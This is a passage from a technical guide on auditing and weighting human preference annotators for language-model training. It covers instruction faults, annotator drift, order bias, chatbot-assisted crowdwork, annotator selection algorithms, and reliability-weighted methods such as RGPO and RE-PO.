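Peer agreement would not reveal this shared mistake. If errors are otherwise independent, two annotators agree on 0.82² + 0.18² = 70 percent of medical comparisons both before and after the change.

To confirm the cause, the company could randomly give half the annotators the old instruction and half the new one, then ask each person one medical question from a large set. The expected gap is 24 points, with a standard error of about 6. If the gap appears, the company should rewrite the instruction and have annotators relabel the medical comparisons they judged under it.

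*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan et al., 2022), a guide to documenting annotation work, recommends testing instructions on a small scale before launch. It cites research in which 94 percent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or had gone unpaid, and reports that unclear instructions often cause rejections. An annotator's appeal against a low score may be the first sign of a fault such as unclear instructions.

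### Declines over a shift or a month

An acceptable average level of agreement can hide a steep decline. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their overall agreement, measured with a variant of kappa, was 0.76, which is "excellent" by the usual thresholds. But agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, and more than half of that drop came between the fourth and fifth batches.

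The researchers had a timestamp for every label, so they could test several explanations. Agreement was about the same on long and short tweets, so harder material probably wasn't the cause. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but the largest change in speed came while agreement was still stable. Two of the three gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, which may mean they were paying less attention to each tweet.

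The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled it within a minute of one another and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines led the students to spread out their work. But the later batches had both longer gaps and lower agreement, so something other than the gaps may have lowered it. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high, since the researchers say the line between negative and neutral is often ambiguous in these tweets. The students couldn't see one another's labels on the platform, but if they sat together and talked, the early agreement would be inflated and a poor standard for judging the later batches. An auditor should ask the students how they worked.

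Accuracy can also fall within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an annotator who classified images almost perfectly for about 120 trials and then deteriorated sharply. Another passed 8 of 10 attention checks but still declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked these annotators because they drifted, so the cases don't show how common drift is. An auditor should plot accuracy against position in the session, because an overall average can hide a decline. For example, someone who is right on 95 percent of the first 120 comparisons and 60 percent of the next 80 still averages 81 percent.

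A sudden change in an annotator's labels points to a different cause from a gradual one. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, two annotators marked which examples annoyed them. Among recent papers, one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat within each batch but jumped from 5.6 percent in the first to 10.0 percent in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Fatigue seems an unlikely cause, because it should build up as a person works. The items came in random order, so the jump affected all types of paper alike and distorted comparisons between them less than it distorted the overall rate.

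### Preference for the first or second response

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe comparisons that NVIDIA bought from Scale AI. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent, with no overall preference in the rest. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have written the second response more often, or that annotators may favour whichever response they read last.

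Showing annotators the same pairs in reverse order would help distinguish a bias towards the second position from a difference in quality. Excluding ties, the second response won 53.3 percent of the time. If annotators favour the second position, it will still win 53.3 percent of the time after the swap. If the second responses were better, they will win just as often when shown first, so the second position's share will fall to 46.7 percent. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) used this check on people, showing them 15 pairs of responses to each instruction and then the same pairs reversed.

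A change to an interface can also reveal an order effect. In August 2009, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange began listing answers with equal scores in random order instead of from oldest to newest. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that users had been up to 30 percent more likely to choose an older answer when the site listed it first. The effect depended on how many answers were on the page, and an earlier study that apparently pooled all the data had found no significant effect.

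If the company randomises the order for each annotator from the start, anyone unaffected by order should choose each side about half the time. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) identifies annotators who don't, including one who chose the left-hand image 77 times and the right-hand image never. In a subset of the reading-difficulty data that Chen and colleagues collected for Crowd-BT, it flags six of 346 annotators, including one who gave only five labels and chose the same side each time. An unbiased annotator would do that about 6 percent of the time, so those five choices alone are weak evidence of bias.

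### Accounts that agree too well

Unusually high agreement between accounts may mean that one person runs several of them or that people are copying answers. In the running example, two annotators share only about three ordinary comparisons, so the auditor has to compare their mistakes on reference questions. Matching mistakes can also be a coincidence. If all 200 annotators answer the same 15 questions with 85 percent accuracy and err independently, about two of the 19,900 pairs will get exactly the same three questions wrong. Hard questions would produce more such pairs, so the auditor should also check whether the accounts work at the same times or from the same place.

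Accounts may also agree because their owners ask the same language model. The best-known early estimate of language model use by crowd workers comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which studied workers summarising medical texts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Language models had written between 33 and 46 percent of the summaries, according to The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*. Summarising is slow for people and easy for a chatbot, so that range is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

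More recent measurements are lower. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyses the keystrokes of 928 participants on Prolific, a platform for research studies, between May and July 2025. About 9 percent submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves, which suggested help from AI or another person.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use more directly. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers against 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to 1 percent of submissions, although 68 percent of the workers had used it for a study at least once. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64 percent of the cases, and the rate did not rise over the period.

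The estimate may be too high because all 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low because the researchers didn't see their use of other AI services. Preference labelling for a vendor may also differ from research studies, since it is more repetitive and can last for weeks.

Two findings matter especially for comparisons. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's AI-use detector covers only open-ended text. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a payment decision and instructions known to forbid AI.

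Annotators who behave this way may even get higher reliability estimates. In the keystroke study, the suspected participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so they would probably do well on reference questions. Checking agreement between annotators may not expose them either. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) found that replacing some people with a language model barely changed the measured reliability of a set of film ratings.

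Other signs are also uncertain. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of 100 with experience of such work, 44 had noticed workers using language models, most often from the style of the writing or unusually fast completion. When annotators only choose between two responses, there is no writing style to examine, and a fast choice may be due to carelessness rather than a language model.

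The company could instead include comparisons on which popular chatbots are known to choose the worse response. An annotator who fails these but passes the other reference questions may be copying a chatbot's answers. The company would have to replace the questions as chatbots improve. It should also combine the evidence for each annotator over many tasks, as Sehgal and colleagues recommend. If 1 percent of the 60,000 labels in the running example came from chatbots, and these were as concentrated among a few annotators as on Prolific, ten annotators would have submitted about 385 of the 600 chatbot labels.

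Before accusing anyone of breaking the rules, the auditor should check what the instructions allow. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, discuss the use of language models and web search. Using a language model can affect the data even when it is permitted. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing people a language model's suggestions shifted their labels toward those suggestions.

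Some people may also corrupt feedback on purpose, and they can answer reference questions carefully to avoid detection.

### Strain shared by many annotators

Working conditions might shift all annotators' labels slightly in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. No experiment has confirmed this hypothesis. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and they don't claim direct evidence of such a shift among preference annotators.

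Let p₀ be the probability that annotators prefer the comforting response under normal conditions. Let f be the share of labels given under strain, and δ the change that strain causes in the probability. The company then observes:

p = p₀ + f × δ

If p₀ = 0.50, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the comforting response wins 53 percent of the time. More labels won't remove the extra 3 percentage points if the same share of them comes from people under strain. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, a 53 percent win rate corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12.

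Reinforcement learning can then amplify the effect. In the idealised case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. With λ = 0.1, two responses that started out equally likely would end up at about 77 percent for the comforting one and 23 percent for the other. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured f or δ.

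A shift of 3 points would be hard to see. Peer agreement on such a comparison would go from 50 to 50.2 percent. Shared conditions also reduce the amount of independent evidence. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, one label from each person is worth:

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 48 independent labels

The margin of error with 48 labels is about 14 points.

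Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One concerns annotators: the longer they have worked with distressing content, the more they should prefer unconditional comfort. The others concern the trained models:

- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones.
- Models trained on labels from different groups of annotators, working under different conditions, should differ most on emotional prompts.
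- Affected models should offer distressed users much more validation than advice or referrals.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected models should be more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

Their audit protocol uses 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. The auditor collects at least five responses to each prompt from every model and measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. A proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model. But GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for Tulu's newly generated comparisons, so the pilot would test whether the measurements work but not whether strained annotators changed a model.

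The four predictions about models are weak tests of the cause because, as the paper acknowledges, a company that deliberately trained its model to comfort distressed users could produce the same pattern. The prediction about annotators is more informative, and a company that runs its own collection has the records to check it. It could randomise when annotators receive the distressing prompts already in their workload, then check whether their labels change on the ordinary comparisons that follow. If they didn't, the hypothesis would be much less plausible, at least for short-term exposure.

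### Published accounts of monitoring

Dataset makers tend to publish more about the labels they removed than about changes to their process. Wang and colleagues asked Scale AI to have three to five annotators judge each task, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more. The researchers then kept only the three most similar labels for each task and dropped the 10 percent of tasks where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They also removed the 22 percent of samples with no overall preference, which raised it to 0.878.

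Keeping only the labels that agree best would raise kappa even if annotators had chosen at random. The researchers see the higher figures as a sign of reliable data, but the kappa of 0.878 describes the filtered dataset, not the annotators. The lower figure, 0.489, is more useful for an audit, as are the tasks the researchers dropped. If many of those tasks were on one topic, the instructions for that topic would be worth checking.

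Díaz and colleagues suggest that teams document how they tested whether their instructions were clear, how they assessed quality and whether they looked into why annotators disagreed. Few datasets come with that much detail. Abdulmumin and colleagues released the timestamp of every label with their Setswana dataset, so other researchers can test their explanation for the fall in agreement.

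## Choosing annotators and assigning questions to them

Once a company has fixed the faults in its process, the remaining differences between annotators can help it decide whom to admit to the pool, whom to keep, and whom to ask about the next comparison. It has to admit people based on a short test, but it can wait for hundreds of labels before deciding whom to keep. Whom to ask next depends on both the annotator and the comparison.

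### Admitting candidates

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers, both on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank several responses to a prompt. They also had candidates write answers to delicate prompts, and graded each answer from 1 to 7. Because they wanted a team that covered many cultural groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, they asked candidates which topics or groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. The cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and an average grade of 6, but the researchers treated them as soft and made the final choice by judgement.

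A cutoff of 75 percent is demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on only 73 percent of comparisons, so some of them might have failed the InstructGPT test if it was as hard.

Later projects report much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families up to August 2025. Meta tested annotators for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension, sensitive topics and grading responses. The documentation ties these tests to people who wrote example answers, and Chalkidis could not tell whether people who compared responses also took them. In 2022, Anthropic instead picked the most prolific workers on Mechanical Turk and deliberately did not filter them by agreement, partly in the hope of more diverse data. Chalkidis found no information on annotator screening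 for GPT-4 and its successors, Gemma or Qwen, and only general statements for Gemini and recent versions of Claude.

### Selecting people who agree with the researchers

Choosing annotators by their agreement with the researchers selects for accuracy when a comparison has a right answer, but otherwise it selects people who share the researchers' views.

A screening test that concentrates on sensitive material, as InstructGPT's did, can remove a minority view that an ordinary sample of comparisons would have left in place. Suppose 70 percent of candidates always prefer cautious answers about medication, 30 percent always prefer direct ones, and the researchers all prefer cautious ones. Every candidate agrees with the researchers on 85 percent of other comparisons, and passing requires agreeing with them on at least 30 of 40. If four of the 40 comparisons concern medication, 99 percent of the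 candidates who prefer cautious answers pass, and 71 percent of those who prefer direct answers do, so the second group shrinks from 30 to 24 percent of the pool. If ten concern medication, a candidate who prefers direct answers has to get all 30 of the others right, which happens less than 1 percent of the time, so almost none of that group remain.

The company would have trouble noticing, because peer agreement on medication would rise and persistent disagreement, τ, would fall to nearly zero. Testing the finished model on the same annotators wouldn't help either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this practice "perilous", because such a test shows only that the model has learned what those annotators reward.

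Ouyang and colleagues also collected preferences from annotators who had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the screened annotators did. But a difference of opinion on sensitive prompts would hardly have changed that result, because people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses 85 percent of the time and only about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content. A better check would compare the two groups' labels on the sensitive prompts alone.

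### Keeping or dismissing annotators

Dismissing weak annotators may improve the data less than a company expects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that excluding people with lower agreement did not help, but taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

The gain from dismissing an annotator depends on who replaces them. Someone who got 10 of 15 reference questions right has an estimated reference accuracy of 0.78 after shrinkage. A new recruit from a pool that averages 0.85 would make about 21 fewer mistakes in 300 comparisons, not counting the extra mistakes recruits make while learning the task. Replacing someone who clicks at random would prevent about 105 mistakes.

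An annotator can also score low because they have given too few labels, as was the case for most of the lowest scores in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. A company should dismiss someone for low accuracy only if the whole uncertainty interval around their estimated accuracy is below the pass mark. Otherwise, it should give them more reference questions.

Some projects also promote annotators. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes researchers choosing "super raters" for qualities such as high agreement. If these raters then settle disputes, the views that got them promoted will count twice.

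### When a noisier annotator is more informative

Barnett and colleagues show that always sending comparisons to the annotator with the highest rationality parameter, β, can be a mistake. Suppose response A is slightly better than B. A near-perfect annotator will always choose A, just as they would if A were far better. A noisier annotator will sometimes choose B, and the frequency of these mistakes indicates how large the difference is. A reward model needs to learn the size of the difference because it determines how strongly training favours one response over the other.

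The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much noise is useful. If the reward difference is d and the annotator picks the better response with probability P, n independent labels estimate d with a standard error of about:

1 / √(n × β² × P × (1 − P))

A higher β makes the choice more sensitive to d, but it also pushes P toward 1, where mistakes become too rare to count. For a difference of 1, the effect is as follows:

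| β | Picks the better response | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56 percent | 1,600 |
| 1 | 73 percent | 130 |
| 2.4 | 92 percent | 57 |
| 5 | 99.3 percent | 150 |
| 10 | 99.995 percent | 5,500 |

The most informative annotator is right about 92 percent of the time, whatever the size of the difference between the two responses. An annotator who is close to guessing is still a poor choice. If the company doesn't yet know which response is better, an annotator with a high β is best, because a single label from them is almost enough to show which one it is.

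Barnett and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, which represents what the system believes so far. For each new pair of items, it considers every annotator in turn, works out how the belief would change after each possible label, and averages the remaining error:

expected error = Σ P(label) × (error of the belief after that label)

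The algorithm asks the annotator with the lowest expected error, updates the belief and moves to the next pair. The paper proves that the belief converges to the true rewards if every β is positive and finite.

The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated restaurant recommendations. A restaurant's reward depended on its cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it was vegan-friendly, and the algorithm had to learn the weight of each feature. It could ask 21 simulated annotators, with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4, to compare 100 random pairs of restaurants. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the weights more accurately than three simpler rules: always asking the annotator with the highest β, choosing an annotator at random, and always asking the one with β = 1. It tended to ask annotators with high β values first and those with lower values later.

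Even the noisier annotators in this test were fairly reliable. Reward differences between random restaurants had a standard deviation of about 30, and an annotator with β = 0.2 would be right 95 percent of the time on a difference of 15. The simulation also gave the algorithm the exact β values. In practice, a company that thinks an annotator's β is 1 when it is 0.5 will underestimate every reward difference by half, because the labels depend only on the product of β and the reward difference.

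### The Hidden Utility Bandit

Barnett's algorithm only learns, and it can ask questions without penalty. In real use, a system also has to decide when to stop asking and act on what it has learned. Freedman and colleagues describe this problem as a Hidden Utility Bandit. In statistics, a bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines.

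The example in the paper is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Each conference offers its own mix of application, benchmark and theory papers, and each type of paper has a relevance to the student that the system cannot see. The system can take two kinds of action each day:

- It can recommend a conference. It then sees which type of paper the student read and earns that type's relevance, without observing the amount.
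- It can ask a professor to compare two types of paper. It sees the answer and pays that professor's fee.

The hidden state is fixed and consists of the relevance of each type of paper and the mix of types at each conference. The system is given each professor's β and fee, and its objective is to maximise total relevance minus fees, with later days counting for less.

Freedman's active teacher selection algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the hidden state. Before each action, it simulates many futures for each conference it could recommend and each professor it could ask. It takes the action with the best average outcome, updates the distribution and repeats. It therefore plans several steps ahead, rather than one as Barnett's algorithm does.

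The researchers ran it on 20 versions of the task, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and charged nothing, so the only loss from asking was a missed recommendation. Active selection earned the highest average reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately. One set of baselines explored for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the relevance scores once, and then always recommended the conference that seemed best. The 100-step and 200-step versions found the best conference about as often as active selection, but earned less. A version of the algorithm that could choose when to ask, but got a random professor, usually failed to find the best conference.

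These comparisons overstate the advantage of active selection. The explore-first baselines always asked the professor with β = 0.01, who picks the better paper only 52 percent of the time even when one has a relevance of 8 and the other 1. A stronger baseline would have asked the professor with β = 50. The experiment also provides little support for asking noisy annotators. In the paper's example, benchmark papers have a relevance of 5, and the best conference depends on whether application papers have a relevance of 8 or 6. The noisy professor would prefer the application paper 50.75 percent of the time in the first case and 50.25 percent in the second, and distinguishing the two cases would take about 40,000 answers. The advantage of choosing which professor to ask probably came from avoiding the two who were almost guessing.

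A second experiment, which like the first involved no people, used COVID-19 tests of different accuracy and price as the "annotators". The options were two vaccines or no vaccine. Active selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. A baseline that chose options at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward but did not identify the better vaccine.

### Requirements for language-model training

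Both algorithms need a probability for every possible reward function, which is feasible only when there are few of them. Three weights with 21 possible values each have 9,261 combinations, but 100 such weights have more than 10¹³². A reward model has far more weights than that, so a company would need an approximation, such as training several reward models and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Freedman and colleagues call this a significant engineering challenge.

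Each annotator's β would also have to be known and stable across topics, and all annotators would have to want the same thing from a response. If they don't, the algorithm will treat a difference in values as noise. The company would have to choose an annotator for each comparison and update the reward model before choosing the next, which is difficult when a vendor assigns the work and delivers labels weekly. Because error rates can be estimated only from many labels, the three labels on each comparison in the running example would provide little information about size unless the reward model could combine evidence from similar prompts.

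Asking annotators directly may be an easier way to learn the size of a difference. Chalkidis reports that Meta asked Llama 2's annotators whether their chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, then trained the reward model to separate the scores accordingly. Annotators may use these words differently, but a company can collect these ratings without knowing anyone's β.

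Simpler rules could use the same insight. For instance, a company could send a comparison to an accurate annotator when several reward models disagree about which response is better, and to several ordinary annotators when the models disagree only about how much better it is.

### Expertise by topic

A single score per person can send questions to the wrong people. Suppose half the comparisons concern medicine and half concern coding:

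| Annotator | Accuracy on medicine | Accuracy on coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Omar | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Tess | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A company that looks only at the last column will give every question to Tess and get 85 percent right. If it instead gives the medical questions to Lena and the coding questions to Omar, it will get 95 percent right.

It is hard to find out who is good at what, because fifteen reference questions spread over four topics leave only about four per topic. Shrinkage helps here too, if the company pulls each topic score toward that person's overall score instead of the pool's average. With a k of 25, four correct medical answers out of four raise Lena's medical estimate only from 0.825 to 0.85, while 38 out of 40 raise it to 0.90. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions, similarly estimates a separate reliability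 for each annotator on each dimension of emotion, and steadies estimates based on little data by assuming in advance that reliabilities average about 0.83.

Companies often use qualifications as a shortcut for choosing annotators. Researchers can use MultiPref, a public dataset, to see what difference qualifications make. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as containing 10,461 comparisons, each with two labels from people who hold a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The public version had only combined labels until *Diverging Preferences* (2024) released the individual ones.

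*Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two groups disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked the six language models in the same order. Both can be true because a ranking depends only on averages. Suppose experts prefer model X to model Y in 60 percent of comparisons and crowdworkers do so in 58 percent. Both groups rank X first, but if their choices on individual comparisons are unrelated, they will disagree 48 percent of the time. Crowdworkers may therefore be good enough for ranking a few models. Who provides the labels matters more when training a reward model, because it learns from each individual label.

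The results don't show that experts give better labels. Two experts who judged the same comparison disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. *ResponseRank* reports that about 26 percent of the labels are ties. If A, B and tie count as three answers, and experts use each about as often as everyone else, chance alone would produce about 64 percent disagreement, and the experts' kappa would be only about 0.2. Disagreement between experts and crowdworkers is evidence of expertise only to the extent that it exceeds the disagreement within each group. Most of these comparisons have no agreed answer, so the labels can't show which group was right. Before paying for specialists, a company could give both groups comparisons it can check, such as code that either runs or fails, and compare their accuracy in each field.

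### Giving all the work to the best annotators

If annotators err independently and every comparison has a right answer, there is a good case for using only the most accurate ones. A majority vote of three annotators who are each 85 percent accurate is right 94 percent of the time. One annotator who is 95 percent accurate does slightly better with a third as many labels.

But the company doesn't know who those annotators are. With the spread of accuracies estimated earlier, about 30 of the 200 would answer all 15 reference questions correctly, and their average true accuracy would be only about 0.91. One label from this group would be less accurate than the majority vote of three ordinary annotators. The majority vote of three annotators from the group would be right 97 to 98 percent of the time, so concentrating the work among them would still improve accuracy by about 4 percentage points.

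The 30 people would then have to judge 2,000 comparisons each instead of 300. Toloka's *Modeling human preference*, the data company's account of one of its own projects, reports that a comparison with a written justification took 10 to 15 minutes. At 10 minutes each, each person's workload would rise from 50 hours to 333, or more than eight full-time weeks. If fatigue lowered accuracy from 0.91 to 0.85, the entire gain would disappear. Toloka limited annotators to 30 tasks a day to keep a few prolific people from biasing the data, but 30 such tasks take five to seven and a half hours, so the cap does little to prevent fatigue.

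The highest-scoring annotators may also hold a narrower range of views. In the earlier medication example, the three annotators who preferred direct answers scored ten points below the other seven, so a company that kept only the highest scorers would lose them. Ranking annotators individually doesn't ensure that the team as a whole covers a range of topics, languages and opinions. Freedman and colleagues warn that β may correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, in which case the algorithm would ask some groups less often. They suggest checking the estimates for such bias and limiting how unevenly the system distributes questions.

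The company can reasonably give most checkable comparisons, such as those about code, to annotators who do well on that topic, with a limit on their hours. It should spread contested comparisons across the whole pool and assign a tenth of all comparisons at random. Without the random tenth, annotators with low scores will get too few comparisons to prove the scores wrong, and specialists who receive the hardest comparisons will look less reliable than they are. In the running example, a random tenth gives each of the 200 annotators 30 labels on comparable work.

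## Changing the training data and the reward model

Better selection and assignment improve future labels, but the company in the running example also has to decide what to do with the 60,000 labels it already owns. The right response depends on what the audit found:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Random clicking or copied answers | Remove the labels |
| A fault that affected everyone, such as a wrong instruction | Fix the fault and collect new labels |
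| Real differences in accuracy | Give labels different weights |
| Similar preferences, but different use of the rating scale | Recalibrate each annotator's ratings |
| Firm disagreement, or a criterion that people read differently | Change what the reward measures |

### Removing, replacing or weighting labels

The company loses nothing by removing the 6,000 labels from the 20 annotators who click at random, but a cutoff at 70 percent accuracy would also discard the votes of annotators who are right 65 percent of the time, which still provide some information. When independent annotators vote on a comparison, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the annotator's odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)). This weight is 0 for a random clicker, 0.62 for an accuracy of 65 percent and 1.99 for 88 percent, so four of the weaker annotators who agree outvote one of the stronger ones.

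Removal can also change whose views the data represent. This happened with the filters that flipped 18.6 percent of verdicts in the study by Ghafouri and colleagues.

Weighting annotators by reliability can't correct an error they all share, such as one caused by the faulty medical instruction, so the company needs new labels for the comparisons that instruction affected.

A weight also changes how much a comparison affects training without changing the preference the model is trained towards. Suppose the company reduces a 7–3 vote for the cautious response to the single label "cautious" and halves its weight. The comparison then has half the effect, but it still trains the model towards a 100 percent preference for the cautious response. If the company keeps all ten labels, they train the model towards a 70 percent preference. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses this share of annotators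 as the training target. With only three labels per comparison, the observed share has a standard deviation of 26 points around a true value of 70 percent, so a model has to learn the share from many similar comparisons.

### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* combines removal, relabelling and weighting in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO fits the Dawid-Skene model with three possible answers: A, B and tie. It labels each comparison with the most probable true answer, then drops those labelled as ties.

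Each annotator's reliability score, q, is the average of three probabilities: recording A when A is the true answer, B when B is, and a tie when the true answer is a tie. The score converts agreement with other annotators into an accuracy. An annotator who never records a tie can score at most 0.67, even if they always identify the better response when there is one. The average on MultiPref was 0.646, so a score near that average may partly reflect reluctance to record ties.

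RGPO then gives each remaining comparison a weight based on how far its annotators agree. Leaving out tie votes, let P be the share of the total reliability score held by annotators who chose A. The consistency s is 1 minus the entropy of the vote, where entropy measures how evenly a vote splits:

s = 1 + P × log₂P + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P)

A unanimous vote gives s = 1 and an even split gives s = 0. The researchers rescale s with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function:

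weight = (tanh(s / λ) + 1) / 2

Here λ controls how strongly the weights differ. At the default setting, λ = 1, the formula gives these weights for comparisons with four votes:

| Vote | Reliability scores | s | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | Any | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3–1 | Dissenter 0.5, others 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 3–1 | All equal | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 3–1 | Dissenter 0.8, others 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 2–2 | All equal | 0 | 0.50 |

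The weights therefore run only from 0.50 to 0.88, and an evenly split comparison keeps 57 percent of the influence of a unanimous one. The appendix also mentions normalising the output to a range from 0 to 1, which would increase the contrast if that is an additional step. Because tie votes are left out, two votes for A and two ties oddly give the same weight as four votes for A, unless the model labels the comparison a tie.

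The researchers trained two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model compares their answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and a length-controlled version of the win rate corrects for the judge's taste for long answers. Arena-Hard does the same with 500 difficult prompts. For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, the win rates in percent were:

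| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Plain DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO without annotators' least confident labels | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| RGPO without the reliability model | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| RGPO without the consistency weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels. On their own, they raise the AlpacaEval score by 1.9 points, and the weights add another 0.8. Without the reliability model, the weights have almost no effect.

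The inferred labels differ from ordinary vote counts mainly in having more ties. The share of ties rises from 12.3 to 29.0 percent on MultiPref and from 11.7 to 31.9 percent on HelpSteer2. RGPO therefore trains on 7,424 MultiPref comparisons, 19 percent fewer than the 9,177 used in plain DPO. Training time per pass also fell by 19 percent, so the smaller dataset explains the speed-up, which the researchers credit partly to better supervision.

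RGPO may therefore work mostly by filtering out contested comparisons. The researchers tested it against a simpler filter that removed labels annotators had marked as "not confident" or "random guess", but these made up only 4 percent of labels. A fairer test would remove the 1,753 additional comparisons with the most evenly split votes, without estimating any annotator's reliability.

The results on HelpSteer2 also suggest that the gain comes mainly from the filter. The public data has no annotator codes, so the researchers grouped labels by their position in the record, treating all the labels in the third position, for example, as one person's. The six positions got scores between 0.479 and 0.699, which may reflect the order in which labels arrived or the difficulty of comparisons that needed extra labels. RGPO nevertheless improved Llama's length-controlled score with DPO by 3.0 points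 on HelpSteer2, compared with 2.7 on MultiPref, where it had real identities, so the gain probably owes little to knowing which annotators are reliable.

On HelpSteer2, plain DPO lowered Llama's AlpacaEval score from 30.3 to 28.8, while RGPO raised it to 31.8, so part of RGPO's improvement over DPO made up for that drop. On Arena-Hard, the RGPO model scored 36.7, just below the untrained model's 36.9. The largest gains were with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. SimPO did badly on HelpSteer2, and RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 6.1 to 26.1, still well below the untrained model.

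Small differences between settings are hard to interpret. When the researchers varied λ from 0.5 to 3, the AlpacaEval score moved between 36.1 and 39.1 with no clear trend. The highest score came at λ = 3, where the weights range only from 0.50 to 0.66, but λ = 2.5 gave one of the lowest. The consistency weights added 0.8 points, much less than the 3-point spread across values of λ.

### RE-PO

RGPO estimates reliability before training, while *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates it during training, using the language model's own preferences as evidence. This lets *RE-PO* use comparisons that only one person labelled, which Dawid-Skene can't use.

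Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded preference, and let η be the probability that this annotator's label matches the true one, as in Crowd-BT. The label can arise in two ways. Either the recorded preference is the true one and the annotator reported it correctly, with probability p × η, or the opposite preference is true and the annotator got it wrong, with probability (1 − p) × (1 − η). The probability that the label is correct is the first case's share of the total:

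w = p × η / (p × η + (1 − p) × (1 − η))

If the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.3, an annotator with η = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. For an annotator with η = 0.6, the weight is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39. The same model probability therefore lowers the less reliable annotator's weight much more, from 0.6 to 0.39 rather than from 0.9 to 0.79.

Training treats the label as correct with weight w and as reversed with weight 1 − w:

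loss = −w × ln(p) − (1 − w) × ln(1 − p)

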